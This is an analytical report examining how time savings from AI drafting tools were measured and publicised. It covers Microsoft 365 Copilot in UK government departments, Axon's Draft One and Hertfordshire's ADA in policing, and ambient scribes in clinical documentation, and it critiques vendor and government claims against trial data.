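DBT's summary stated that the evaluation had found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and this statement made the news. The summary added that colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. This was based on six colleagues, five of them in one focus group.

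The department explained that productivity gains had not been a key aim and that it had therefore collected little data on them, even though "productivity" was one of the three themes it set out at the start. Under that heading it asked only about time savings and extra tasks. It did not count briefings, cases or anything else that staff produced, and it had no figures from before the pilot, so it could hardly have detected even a large rise in output.

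Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) said in its headline that the trial had found "time savings but no productivity improvement", but did not mention how little data there was. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* had a similar headline but did explain the limitation. Readers who concluded that Copilot had failed a productivity test were misled, because DBT never ran one. The department can fairly be criticised for being unable to say, after a pilot with 1,000 licences, whether the saved time had done any good.

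Thomas and Woolgar (2025) left the sentence about productivity out of the department's own summary, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*. They listed the tasks on which Copilot saved time and those on which it did not, and said that work on value for money was still under way.

### Users and non-users at the Department for Work and Pensions

GDS and DBT relied on users to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a comparison group instead. The department gave licences to 3,549 head-office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. In February 2025 it surveyed all of them, and 1,716 replied. In March it surveyed 9,300 staff without a licence, chosen at random to match the users' grades and business areas, and 2,535 replied.

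Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails, searching for information and summarising documents. DWP then used regression to estimate the difference in time between Copilot users and non-users, holding constant other factors such as grade, age and type of job. It reported that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day.

This is an improvement because DWP used non-users' times instead of users' guesses, and so did not credit Copilot with anything that shortened everyone's work that winter. DWP also fixed its analysis plan before collecting the data, so it could not try many versions and publish the most flattering one.

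#### Why the estimate nearly doubled

Without adjustment, users spent 10 minutes less than non-users. Adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health raised the difference only to 11 or 12 minutes. When DWP also controlled for people's prior interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes.

Allowing for keenness on AI increased DWP's estimate of the time saved, although most people would expect it to reduce the estimate because volunteers are keener than average. DWP's explanation is that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like to experiment or polish their emails. If so, a plain comparison understates the saving because it compares keen, slower workers who have Copilot with less keen, quicker workers who don't.

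That could be true. But DWP asked about earlier interest months after users had got the tool, and acknowledged that using Copilot may have influenced the answers. Someone who found it useful will probably remember having been excited from the start. In that case, the control for earlier interest partly measures how well Copilot worked for that person, and adjusting for it can make the estimate less accurate. The two groups also differed more in initial interest than in anything else DWP measured, so there were relatively few keen non-users or indifferent users for a like-for-like comparison.

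The 95% interval for the final estimate is 17 to 22 minutes. With every control except the two about AI, it is 9 to 14 minutes. The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of one survey question affects the estimate more than chance variation does. A cautious reader might treat the two estimates, 19 and 11 minutes, as equally defensible.

#### Nineteen minutes of what?

There is a further puzzle about the unit. DWP published a separate estimate for each task:

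| Task | Estimated saving (minutes a day) |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 26 |
| Writing an email | 25 |
| Summarising information | 24 |
| Producing or editing written materials | 20 |
| Scheduling meetings | 19 |
| Checking own writing | 17 |
| Data analysis or coding | 15 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 9 |

The savings on the eight tasks add up to 155 minutes and average 19.4. The department described its measure as an average across the eight tasks, so the headline figure looks like the average saving per task, not the total a person saves in a day.

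If so, the total would be over two and a half hours, about a third of the working day, which is not believable. It also conflicts with what the same users said when DWP asked them directly how much time Copilot saved: 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, 27% said less than 30 minutes, and the rest reported no saving. Applying GDS's method to these answers gives about 37 minutes a day.

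The excess is likely due to double counting. Somebody who spends an hour on a submission may enter that hour under searching, writing and checking, and any difference between the groups then appears three times. Whatever the cause, the 19 minutes and GDS's 26 don't measure the same thing, so it is wrong to call the 19 more conservative. The comparison shows that users reported spending less time on routine tasks than non-users did, but it doesn't reliably show how much less.

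DWP also recorded each answer as the bottom of its range, so 15 to 30 minutes counted as 15. This makes the recorded times low, but it can still overstate the saving, which is the difference between two such times. If the next range starts at 30, a non-user who spends 31 minutes on email and a user who spends 29 differ by two minutes, but the method records a saving of 15.

#### What a comparison group could not repair

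The users had volunteered, or their colleagues or managers had nominated them, and DWP gave out licences on a first-come, first-served basis. Regression can adjust for differences measured in a survey, but not for being well organised or having a helpful manager. There was no survey from before the trial that DWP could have used to check whether the two groups had worked at the same speed to begin with.

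Both groups also estimated their own times, but only the Copilot users had something to gain. Their licences were due to run out at the end of March 2025, and 77% of users told DWP in February that they were extremely interested in keeping theirs. Even an honest user who hoped to keep Copilot, and was unsure whether emails took 25 minutes or 35, had a reason to pick the lower range.

Allocating licences at random would have avoided the bias of relying on volunteers, and DBT allocated roughly 300 this way. Comparing the staff who received them with similar staff who were not picked would have been a randomised trial. But DBT collected diaries only from licence holders, and fewer than 60 of the diaries it received came from the random group. It used this group to check whether volunteers were more satisfied than others (they were not), but not to measure time savings against staff without licences.

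### How ministers and Microsoft used the 26 minutes

On 2 June 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, reported the GDS result to MPs in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). He called the methodology robust and said people were saving an average of 26 minutes a day. He did not mention that users had estimated this themselves, but he said that 17% had noticed no clear saving and called for better tracking of benefits. He said the full report would come out shortly, so that day MPs could not yet see how GDS had got the number.

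The UK government's press release of the same day, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, said the savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back, every year. Multiplying 13 days by 20,000 people and dividing by a 230-day working year gives this number, so it assumes that all 20,000 saved as much time as the 7,115 who answered. Counting only those who answered gives about 400 people.

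A note at the bottom of the press release explained that the savings were self-reported. It then said that the figures were "averaged across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals", which was wrong, or at best very loosely worded. A journalist who read the notes would have believed that 20,000 people had given an estimate.

The press release also praised work coaches at DWP, who advise jobseekers, for using Copilot to personalise their advice, and it quoted one who had been "involved in the trial". DWP's evaluation, seven months later, stated that its trial had given no access to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the work coach had some other kind of access or a post at head office. DWP's results are about office staff, so they don't show whether Copilot helps people who see the public all day.

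In a quotation for the announcement, Darren Hardman, chief executive of Microsoft UK, described the 26 minutes as less time on admin and "more time delivering what matters", but GDS had been unable to find out how people spent the time. Microsoft then republished the announcement almost word for word as *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, including the mistaken note about the 20,000. It also held a webinar with GDS to present the findings, which it advertised as *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*.

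In a newsletter article for business leaders, Microsoft disclosed that the GDS results were self-reported. A few paragraphs later, it said AI can deliver "measurable ROI, fast". Calculating ROI, or return on investment, requires a cost and a value for the time saved, and the GDS evaluation has neither. Microsoft had turned an agency's claim into its own, and the government's name made it more persuasive than a claim Microsoft could have produced alone.

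The later DWP figure got similar treatment on a smaller scale. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) repeated DWP's own claim in its headline, that staff save 19 minutes per day. A reader would need to add up the eight tasks to suspect that anything was wrong.

By then departments had moved from trials to buying licences. Nine of the 12 organisations in the GDS trial kept theirs, according to Microsoft, and the government expanded to 31,000 licences. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reported that HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, had bought 32,000 and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026. Tax staff had reported the smallest savings in Microsoft's chart, although HMRC also employs many people in other professions.

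Official evaluations have repeatedly appeared long after the trials they describe. DWP's evaluation came out ten months after its trial ended and noted that newer versions of Copilot might perform differently. In September 2026 the government published the Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of an AI assistant the department had built itself. That trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025, and a new department had replaced DBT by the time the results appeared.

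## Police reports and witness statements

None of the Copilot evaluations timed civil servants at their real work. Police reports are easier to time because officers usually file them through a system that records when they opened each report and sent it for approval. Adams and colleagues used those timestamps to test Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool, in Manchester, New Hampshire.

The criminologists Fradella and White (2026) write in *AI is writing police reports* that hundreds of US police departments now use Draft One. They note that nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so lawyers often settle a case with the police report as their main account of what happened. An officer who checks a draft carelessly can therefore do real harm, but careful checking uses up some of the time the tool saves.

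### From body-camera audio to a signed report

After an incident, the officer's body camera uploads its audio and software transcribes it. The officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether they made an arrest. Axon's software sends the transcript and these details to an OpenAI language model, along with Axon's own instructions, and the model writes a narrative in the style of a police report. Axon advertises drafts within five minutes of an incident ending.

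The transcript contains only what the microphone picked up. If an officer sees a bruise or a broken window and nobody mentions it, the draft will leave it out. Manchester therefore taught its officers to say aloud what they were doing and finish with a spoken summary. Axon has since let officers add narration or typed notes before the model writes the draft.

The software also leaves gaps, marked INSERT, for the officer to fill. A sample traffic-stop draft in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a gap for the officer's reason for giving a warning instead of a citation, and another for what happened after the recording stopped. Axon told the Manchester researchers that it also puts deliberate errors in drafts to make officers read them.

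After correcting the draft, officers sign a statement that Draft One generated it and that they have reviewed it. EFF found that they can then paste the text into their report, and that the draft disappears when they close the window. Police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that officers typically copy the draft into Word, revise it there and then move it to the records system. Officers still have to fill in the rest of the report, which usually means a separate entry for each victim, witness, suspect and piece of evidence.

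Officers can't catch every error in a draft by checking whether it makes sense. Fradella and White describe a test in Australia, reported in October 2026, in which police ran Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. In the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. Because the draft was plausible, an officer could catch the mistake only by remembering the conversation or checking the recording.

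### Where Axon's figures came from

The 82% figure came from Robert Younger, a Fort Collins sergeant whose statement Police Magazine carried when Axon launched Draft One in April 2024. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, later reported that the same department averaged 8 minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without, a 65% reduction. Younger may have been describing a different batch of reports, but a buyer who asked Fort Collins for its numbers would have received a smaller figure than the one in the press release.

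Individual officers' stories tend to compare the time it takes to write a finished report with the time it takes AI to produce a raw draft. An Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press (2024) that a report that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes appeared in eight seconds, which does not include the time to read it. In Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves, but that figure is a poor guide to how much time they saved, because reading and checking the rest also takes time.

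Axon also said at the launch that the tool saved officers an hour a day, and cited "agency trials" as its source. Its largest figure came a year later, in April 2025, when it announced that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 incident reports, or 22 minutes a report (Axon, 2025). It explained that users fill in a survey, which includes a question on whether they saved time. The total is a self-reported saving multiplied by the number of reports.

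By October 2026, Axon claimed on its website that Draft One cut report-writing time in half, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). This is well short of 82%, even though the tool has presumably improved. Axon's chief executive talks of freeing up 25% of an officer's time, as Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reported. Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* mentions claims of 80% to 90% from Axon and a competitor, Truleo.

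### The Manchester trial

Manchester's police department wanted to test Draft One before introducing it. Of 85 patrol officers who agreed to take part, Adams and colleagues randomly chose 42 to get the tool, while the other 43 carried on as usual. Officers with the tool watched a 17-minute training video in May 2024. For 755 reports, the researchers counted the minutes between the officer opening a new report and sending it for review. They had registered their analysis plan in advance.

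Manchester's earlier reports had taken 55 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 47 minutes. The researchers calculated from this that 351 reports in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute saving. They found no significant effect.

The calculation was optimistic. The standard deviation during the trial was 519 minutes, so detecting a 10-minute saving would have required about 42,000 reports in each group. A few extreme cases caused the wide spread. Leaving out the 23 reports that took more than four hours cuts the average for officers without the tool from 111 minutes to 51. Some of those reports must have stayed open for days, with the clock running while officers answered other calls or went home.

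Adams and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in several ways that reduce the influence of the longest reports. The intervals below are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Reports included | Number | Estimated effect of the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All, on a logarithmic scale | 755 | 2% faster | 20% faster to 20% slower |
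| Without the longest 5% | 717 | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under four hours | 732 | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour | 496 | No difference (0.4 minutes slower) | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The top row is almost useless because it is compatible with both a very large saving and a very large loss. The other rows are much more informative. When the longest 5% of reports are excluded, the trial has roughly the power its designers wanted, and the data are hard to reconcile with a saving of more than about four minutes.

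The analyses that leave out long reports would miss the benefit if Draft One mostly helped by stopping reports from dragging on overnight. The logarithmic analysis keeps every report but measures percentage changes, so one three-day report can't dominate. Its results are consistent with a time saving of up to about 20%. That range includes a 10% saving, which would be five minutes on a typical report, but a saving of 82%, or even of half, is far outside it.

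The researchers' difference-in-differences analysis of 6,084 reports from a full year also showed no significant time saving. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate was a reduction of about 7%, with a range from 21% faster to 10% slower. This analysis checks the trial's comparison but does not cover a year's use of the tool, since only about one report in eight came from the trial.

#### Whether Fort Collins and Manchester could both be right

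Fort Collins's 82% may cover only the narrative, while Manchester timed the whole report, including data entry that Draft One does not touch. That would explain the gap in percentages but not the gap in minutes saved. If officers saved 15 minutes on the narrative, as the Fort Collins averages imply, the whole report should also take 15 minutes less, and the Manchester data rule out a saving that large on ordinary reports.

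Adams and colleagues suggest that Manchester's officers may have had less to gain than officers elsewhere. Many police already use templates and stock phrases for common offences, and filling the gaps in an AI draft is similar to filling in a template. A department whose officers write long reports from scratch could see a larger saving. The trial took place in one medium-sized American department, so it cannot rule this out.

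The trial may also have measured writing time differently in the two groups. Training instructed officers with the tool to open the report in the records system before generating the draft, because the researchers needed the timestamp. The other group kept to its usual habits. If some of them started writing in Word or a notebook before opening the report, the system missed part of their writing time, and the trial would have understated the time Draft One saved. Nothing suggests that this was common, but timestamps can't show whether it happened, as an observer in the station could have.

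Adams and colleagues describe the model, an early one, as GPT-4 in the main text. In a footnote, they cite Axon as saying that the version in use when they wrote was "GPT4-mini". Models have improved a lot since, so officers today probably spend less time fixing bad drafts than Manchester's did. A better model would not help with the data entry or with anything the microphone missed.

#### An hour a day

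The Manchester data also allow a rough check of Axon's claim that its tool saves officers an hour a day. The 85 officers filed 6,084 reports in a year, or about 72 each. At 55 minutes a report, that is 66 hours of report writing a year, or 18 minutes a shift over 220 shifts. Even a tool that finished every report instantly would not have saved these officers an hour a day.

The count probably leaves out follow-up reports and other paperwork, and officers in busier places will write more. But at Axon's own average saving of 22 minutes a report, an officer has to write nearly three reports a day to save an hour. A chief can find out in an afternoon whether the department's officers write that many.

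#### What the officers believed

In a survey after the trial, about half of the officers who had used Draft One said it had saved them time. In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams says the trial data show that this was not true. That goes a little too far, because an average near zero could also mean that some officers gained time and others lost it. The survey does show that a chief who relies on officers' impressions could easily buy a tool that leaves total hours unchanged. Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the study, suggested to Proof News that less mental effort can feel like less time.

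Manchester decided not to buy. According to Adams, Axon quoted more than $500,000 for its full evidence platform including Draft One, equal to 23% of the department's budget after staff pay. Draft One alone would have taken about 11%.

### Anchorage

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached the same decision after a three-month trial in 2024. The deputy chief told Alaska Public Media, in remarks that EFF quoted, that besides spending time reviewing drafts, officers had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud, because the software worked from the camera's audio.

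This is weaker evidence than the Manchester trial because it rests on an official's account, not a published comparison. Adams says in the podcast that more and more agencies have found no time savings from Draft One, but he doesn't name them, and he is not a neutral judge of whether others have confirmed his own result.

### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

The best-known British test, by Hertfordshire Constabulary, used a different tool for a harder job. The force answers some domestic abuse calls by video, and in the pilot a program called ADA (Anathem Digital Assistant) transcribed the interview with the victim. Within two or three minutes after the interview, it produced a draft witness statement, material for a risk assessment and a summary for colleagues. The officer corrected the statement and the victim signed it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied the first version for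 the Open University in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*.

A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, and ADA was poor at this. Officers found words in its drafts, such as "insidious", that the victim had not used. The drafts sometimes included everyone mentioned on the call, even a new partner who had nothing to do with the offence, and jumbled the order of events. In one case that an officer had already written up by hand, the victim said that her partner had knocked the phone out of her hand when she called 999. In ADA's draft, he took the phone and disconnected the call. A defence lawyer could use a discrepancy like that to challenge the statement.

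Early versions also invented details, such as a height and hair colour that nobody had given. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought an officer might have to rework about half of one sample they examined. ADA made fewer than half as many grammatical errors as officers, but its statements were harder to read.

#### The 18.5 extra minutes

The evaluation is often cited for its estimate, based on figures from the force's control room, that ADA added 18.5 minutes of work per incident. When officers used ADA on incidents that became criminal investigations, the video call took 6 minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer. On non-crime incidents, the call took 2 minutes longer and the paperwork 12 minutes longer.

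Walley and Glasspoole-Bird do not set out how they combined these, but about 11% of the video calls led to a witness statement. If the same share became investigations, the average is:

(0.11 × 54) + (0.89 × 14) ≈ 18.4 minutes

The 18.5-minute figure is probably a weighted average of two very different effects, and most of it comes from the shorter, non-crime incidents. The control room's data showed an increase of almost an hour for the cases in which a statement matters most.

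Neither number is strong evidence. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird warn that there were too few ADA incidents to judge time saved with confidence, and they could not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Officers were still developing the tool while they used it, reporting faults and keeping a log of errors, which must have slowed them down. ADA's cases were not randomly assigned, so they may have been more complicated than the others. The evaluators called the evidence on productivity mixed and inconclusive.

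People, including sceptics, tend to leave out those warnings when they repeat the number. In a post by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, Adams lists the Hertfordshire result as an 18.5-minute increase per incident, without mentioning the sample or the pilot's early stage.

The interviews are more useful than the figures for minutes saved, because they show which officers gained. An officer with dyslexia described "huge" time savings and could pay more attention to the victim because they no longer had to type notes. Experienced officers who wrote well saved less, and one found that editing a disjointed statement took longer than writing it from scratch. If this pattern is general, a force's average saving will depend on who gets the licences, and a force could do better by giving the tool to officers who struggle with writing than to everyone.

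Some of the extra work comes after the officer has finished. Prosecutors need to know about every version of the transcript and statement, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected this to add at least three documents per case to list and, on request, redact and supply. The two were also told that colleagues had begun checking the statements a second time before the file went to prosecutors. Forces that time only the officer who uses the tool will miss this extra work.

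By the time the evaluation appeared in March 2025, a completely revised second version of ADA was ready for testing, and the evaluators expected it to be better.

#### The College of Policing's assistant

The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* describes a larger British evaluation, with pilots of the AI assistant CoPA at Greater Manchester Police and British Transport Police. CoPA answers officers' questions about legal procedure, evidence and case law from approved sources, so any saving would come from less searching rather than faster writing. The plan is to compare CoPA's accuracy with that of other AI assistants, and to work out its full cost as well as its benefits, which few of the evaluations described above have done.

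The evaluators intended to choose their method for measuring impact only after deciding which uses of CoPA to study, so the plan does not guarantee a comparison group. The College also has an interest in the result, because its Centre for Police Productivity built CoPA and is tasked with helping forces free up the 38 million officer hours that a government-commissioned review identified as possible savings. Crest Advisory, an outside consultancy, is also working on the evaluation, but the result will still be an agency claim.

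### Whether the reports are any better

Draft One could save time even if officers write no faster. Supervisors send many police reports back for changes, and if AI drafts passed the first time, officers and supervisors would both have less work. Adams and colleagues raised this possibility in the 2024 paper.

In a study released in 2026, Adams and co-authors had 92 police supervisors rate 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them written with Draft One. The supervisors had been responsible for approving reports for almost 22 years on average. They did not know which reports had been written with Draft One, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance. They produced 354 sets of ratings in total.

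Supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, so on this evidence AI drafts do not reduce the need for corrections. Overall quality did not differ reliably either. On accuracy alone, the supervisors rated the AI reports lower (*p* = .038), meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time if there were no real difference. Adams told the ACLU that the effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

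The accuracy result is suggestive at best. The supervisors scored six aspects of each report, and testing more aspects makes it more likely that one will look significant by luck. With six independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value of .038 or lower is about 21%. A common correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, which gives .008, and the accuracy result falls far short of that stricter threshold. This objection would be much weaker if the researchers had named accuracy in advance as the most important aspect.

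Adams and his co-authors also point out that all six scores went against the AI reports, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time. That calculation treats the scores as independent, but the same person gave a report all six scores, and a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. The agreement between the scores is therefore much weaker evidence than the 3% figure suggests.

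There were also only 20 AI reports, so a few bad ones could have pulled the average down. Supervisors rated how accurate the reports seemed, which could be higher or lower than their actual accuracy. In the Australian test, an officer found the invented threat by going back to the footage, but a supervisor with only the text would have had no reason to doubt it.

The evidence that Draft One did not improve reports is stronger than the evidence that it made them worse. If it had made them clearly better, supervisors this experienced should have approved more of them. Supervisors also rated the AI reports as less complete but approved just as many, which is a warning about oversight.

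Axon's *Draft One* quality overview is more favourable. It describes a double-blind study in which 24 experts rated AI-assisted reports significantly better on terminology and coherence, and similar on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a language model can easily improve wording and accuracy was not one of the five qualities Axon listed.

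### Axon's reply

When Proof News asked about the gap between Axon's figures and the independent research, Axon spokesperson Rasleen Krupp said the company's numbers came from the experiences of many agencies and cited the 2.2 million minutes.

The 2.2 million minutes come from the kind of question that about half of Draft One users in Manchester, New Hampshire, also answered favourably, even though the records system there showed no time saving. One department cannot represent all of American policing, but asking more officers in more places would not fix this problem.

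*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) is a research paper by Axon's staff about the company's report drafter. Officers said the tool saved them 21.9 minutes a report, or 42% of the usual time. This is almost identical to the 22 minutes from Axon's survey, but it is not independent support, because the company again relied on users' own estimates. In the ACLU's post, Adams wrote that no independent evaluation supported the claims vendors were making to police departments. He wrote two of the studies in question, but his description fits the evidence on time savings set out here. A November 2026 paper on AI and police video, *From Weapons to Events*, still cites the Manchester trial for the effect of AI drafting on completion time.

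Axon's strongest argument would be that the product has changed, since officers can now check a draft with the footage and transcript beside it, which should make checking quicker. But Forbes obtained emails from Lafayette police through a public records request and reported, according to Techdirt, that after seven months of testing Axon's newer tool, Form One, many officers thought it was wasting their time. One wrote that it did not save time and that its inaccuracies needed editing. These emails are also impressions, and satisfied officers have less reason to write them, so they prove little about the average. They do show that officers don't always credit a new AI tool with saving time.

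Draft One works with Axon Records, the company's own records system. For departments that use both, Axon or its customers could probably compare when officers with and without the tool open and submit their reports, which would settle much of the question of whether Draft One saves time.

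## Clinical notes in hospitals and general practice

Doctors also spend much of the day writing up conversations, and companies sell them similar software. An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The clinician edits the draft, adds it to the patient's record and signs it. The NHS calls these products ambient voice technology, and some also write letters and referrals.

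The claims for AI scribes are large. TORTUS, a British company, advertises its product with a case study from a London emergency department titled *47 minutes back per shift. One more patient seen*. Some American claims run to about an hour a day, according to TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*. Hospitals make claims too. Oxford University Hospitals tried four scribes and announced that almost 90% of clinicians had reported spending less time on documentation, according to HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026). That figure is the share of clinicians who felt they had saved time, and it doesn't show how much they saved.

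The large number in the title of *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) can mislead readers about the evidence for time savings. The study logged how clinicians edited all those notes, but asked only 177 clinicians whether they had saved time. Some of its authors are affiliated with Tandem Health, which sells the scribe.

The evidence is better in medicine than in policing because hospital record systems log how long clinicians spend on notes. American researchers have used these logs in two randomised trials and one very large comparison. Several of the hospitals studied belong to public universities.

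### Twenty-three seconds a note

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, studied 238 outpatient doctors at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each doctor to use Nabla, to use Microsoft's Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX) Copilot, or to work as usual. DAX Copilot is a medical scribe, separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025.

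Doctors using the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, a drop of 41 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, leaving a saving of 23 seconds. The researchers' adjusted estimate was a 9.5% reduction (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%).

Doctors used the Nabla scribe in only 29.5% of their visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, the saving averaged about 78 seconds per visit. But the doctors chose when to use the scribe, and probably did so where they expected it to help, so a hospital could not count on saving 78 seconds with every patient.

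DAX Copilot users spent 1.7% less time on notes than the comparison group, with an interval from 9.4% less to 5.9% more, so the trial found no significant saving. The trial compared each scribe with no scribe, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between DAX Copilot and Nabla on the borderline of significance, so the results don't establish that Nabla is the better product.

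Nabla's announcement, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), gave the 9.5% and the DAX figure correctly. It left out the low use, the "occasional" clinically significant inaccuracies that doctors had reported, and the fact that 9.5% meant 23 seconds, which a hospital manager might not guess. It also gave 48,000 as the number of visits across all three groups, but that figure covers only the two scribe groups, and the total was about 72,000. This is still an unusually good vendor claim, because the 9.5% comes from a randomised trial that anyone can look up.

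UCLA Health also mistakenly wrote that Nabla's reduction was "9.5% larger" than the comparison group's. Nabla's reduction was 41 seconds, more than twice the comparison group's 18. UCLA Health disclosed that it drafted the release with help from Anthropic's Claude and that the authors reviewed it.

UCLA and the National Institutes of Health funded the trial, not the vendors, so it is close to an independent evaluation. However, Lukac is UCLA Health's chief AI officer and may have a say in what it buys.

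Other studies with comparison groups have also found smaller savings. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reviews a study of 3,442 physicians in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes with a scribe and from 5.0 to 4.7 without one, so the reduction was about 12 seconds larger with a scribe. A before-and-after study of 19 heavy DAX users in the same review found a saving of 1.8 minutes a visit.

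### The Wisconsin trial

Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested Abridge, another scribe, from August 2024 to March 2025. They used a stepped-wedge design, randomly dividing 66 clinicians into three waves of 22 that received the tool in turn. Clinicians still waiting served as the comparison group. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the hospital had bought the licences for clinical use regardless of the trial. The hospital could not have given the scribe to everyone at once in any case.

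Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (interval 10 to 33) when they had the AI scribe Abridge, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They used it for 38% of notes.

UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, gave the saving as 30 minutes a day and quoted Joel Gordon, the hospital's chief medical information officer, as saying that a trial like theirs "provides indisputable data". The press office may have rounded up generously, or it may have used a different result, as the trial also estimated a reduction of 0.50 hours (30 minutes) a day in work outside working hours. That estimate was much less robust, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the highest 3% of daily observations.

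### 8,581 clinicians

The largest study was not randomised. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who got an AI scribe (Abridge, Ambience or DAX Copilot) with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic hospital groups between June 2023 and August 2025. Having a scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation (about 10%) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall (about 3%) for every eight hours of scheduled appointments.

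The overall saving is smaller because clinicians apparently spent some of the time saved on other work in the record, such as checking notes or answering patients' messages. Of the two figures, 13.4 minutes is closer to a net saving.

At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to use a scribe. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which cannot correct for when clinicians made that choice. A doctor might sign up in an unusually bad month and then spend less time on notes only because the month ended. This is less of a worry because adopters and non-adopters mostly followed similar trends before adoption.

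The unadjusted averages show a smaller saving than the headline estimate of 16 minutes. Adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes, while the other clinicians' time rose by about seven, and the estimate counts that rise as part of the saving. A hospital checking its own records might therefore find far fewer than 16 minutes freed, though seven is probably too low because the "after" averages include months before some adopters had received their scribe. Similarly, visits fell in both groups, and the estimated gain of 0.49 visits a week reflects a smaller fall among adopters.

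Time spent in the record outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance. The drop was statistically significant in some alternative analyses, so scribes may have cut evening work a little.

Primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, the most of the three specialty groups, while surgical clinicians saved seven. General practice is therefore a more promising place for scribes than the average suggests. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits also saved 27 minutes, but people who find a tool helpful will use it more, so pushing reluctant colleagues to use it as often might not save them as much. Rotenstein and colleagues put the share of these heavy users at about 32% of adopters. Excluding the quarter of adopters with no usage data raises it to 43%.

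#### A headline with the wrong unit

In May 2026, 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises research for clinicians, reported this study under a headline that gave the saving as "16 minutes per encounter", meaning per visit. The paper reports 16 minutes saved per eight hours of scheduled appointments. If each appointment lasts half an hour, the saving is one minute per visit, and the headline figure is 16 times too high.

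The paper's own figures show that the headline saving of 16 minutes per patient is impossible. Before they had a scribe, adopters spent 2.68 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, or about ten minutes for each of 16 patients.

Other write-ups contained smaller errors. The Medical Republic's sceptical article *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* overstated the benefit by giving the 0.49 extra visits as a daily figure instead of a weekly one. Mass General Brigham, one of the five hospital groups, described the savings as "daily" in *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, which is true only for someone with eight hours of booked appointments every day. Adopters averaged about 28 visits a week. At half an hour each, that is 14 hours of appointments, and the saving would be about 28 minutes a week.

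The table converts the main results to a day of 16 half-hour visits with one note each.

| Study | Scribe | Published saving on notes | Over 16 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | DAX Copilot | 1.7% (not significant) | About 1 minute |
| Lukac and colleagues | Nabla | 23 seconds a note | 6 minutes |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Abridge, Ambience, DAX Copilot | 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 16 minutes |
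| Afshar and colleagues | Abridge | 22 minutes a day | 22 minutes, if the clinicians' days were this full |

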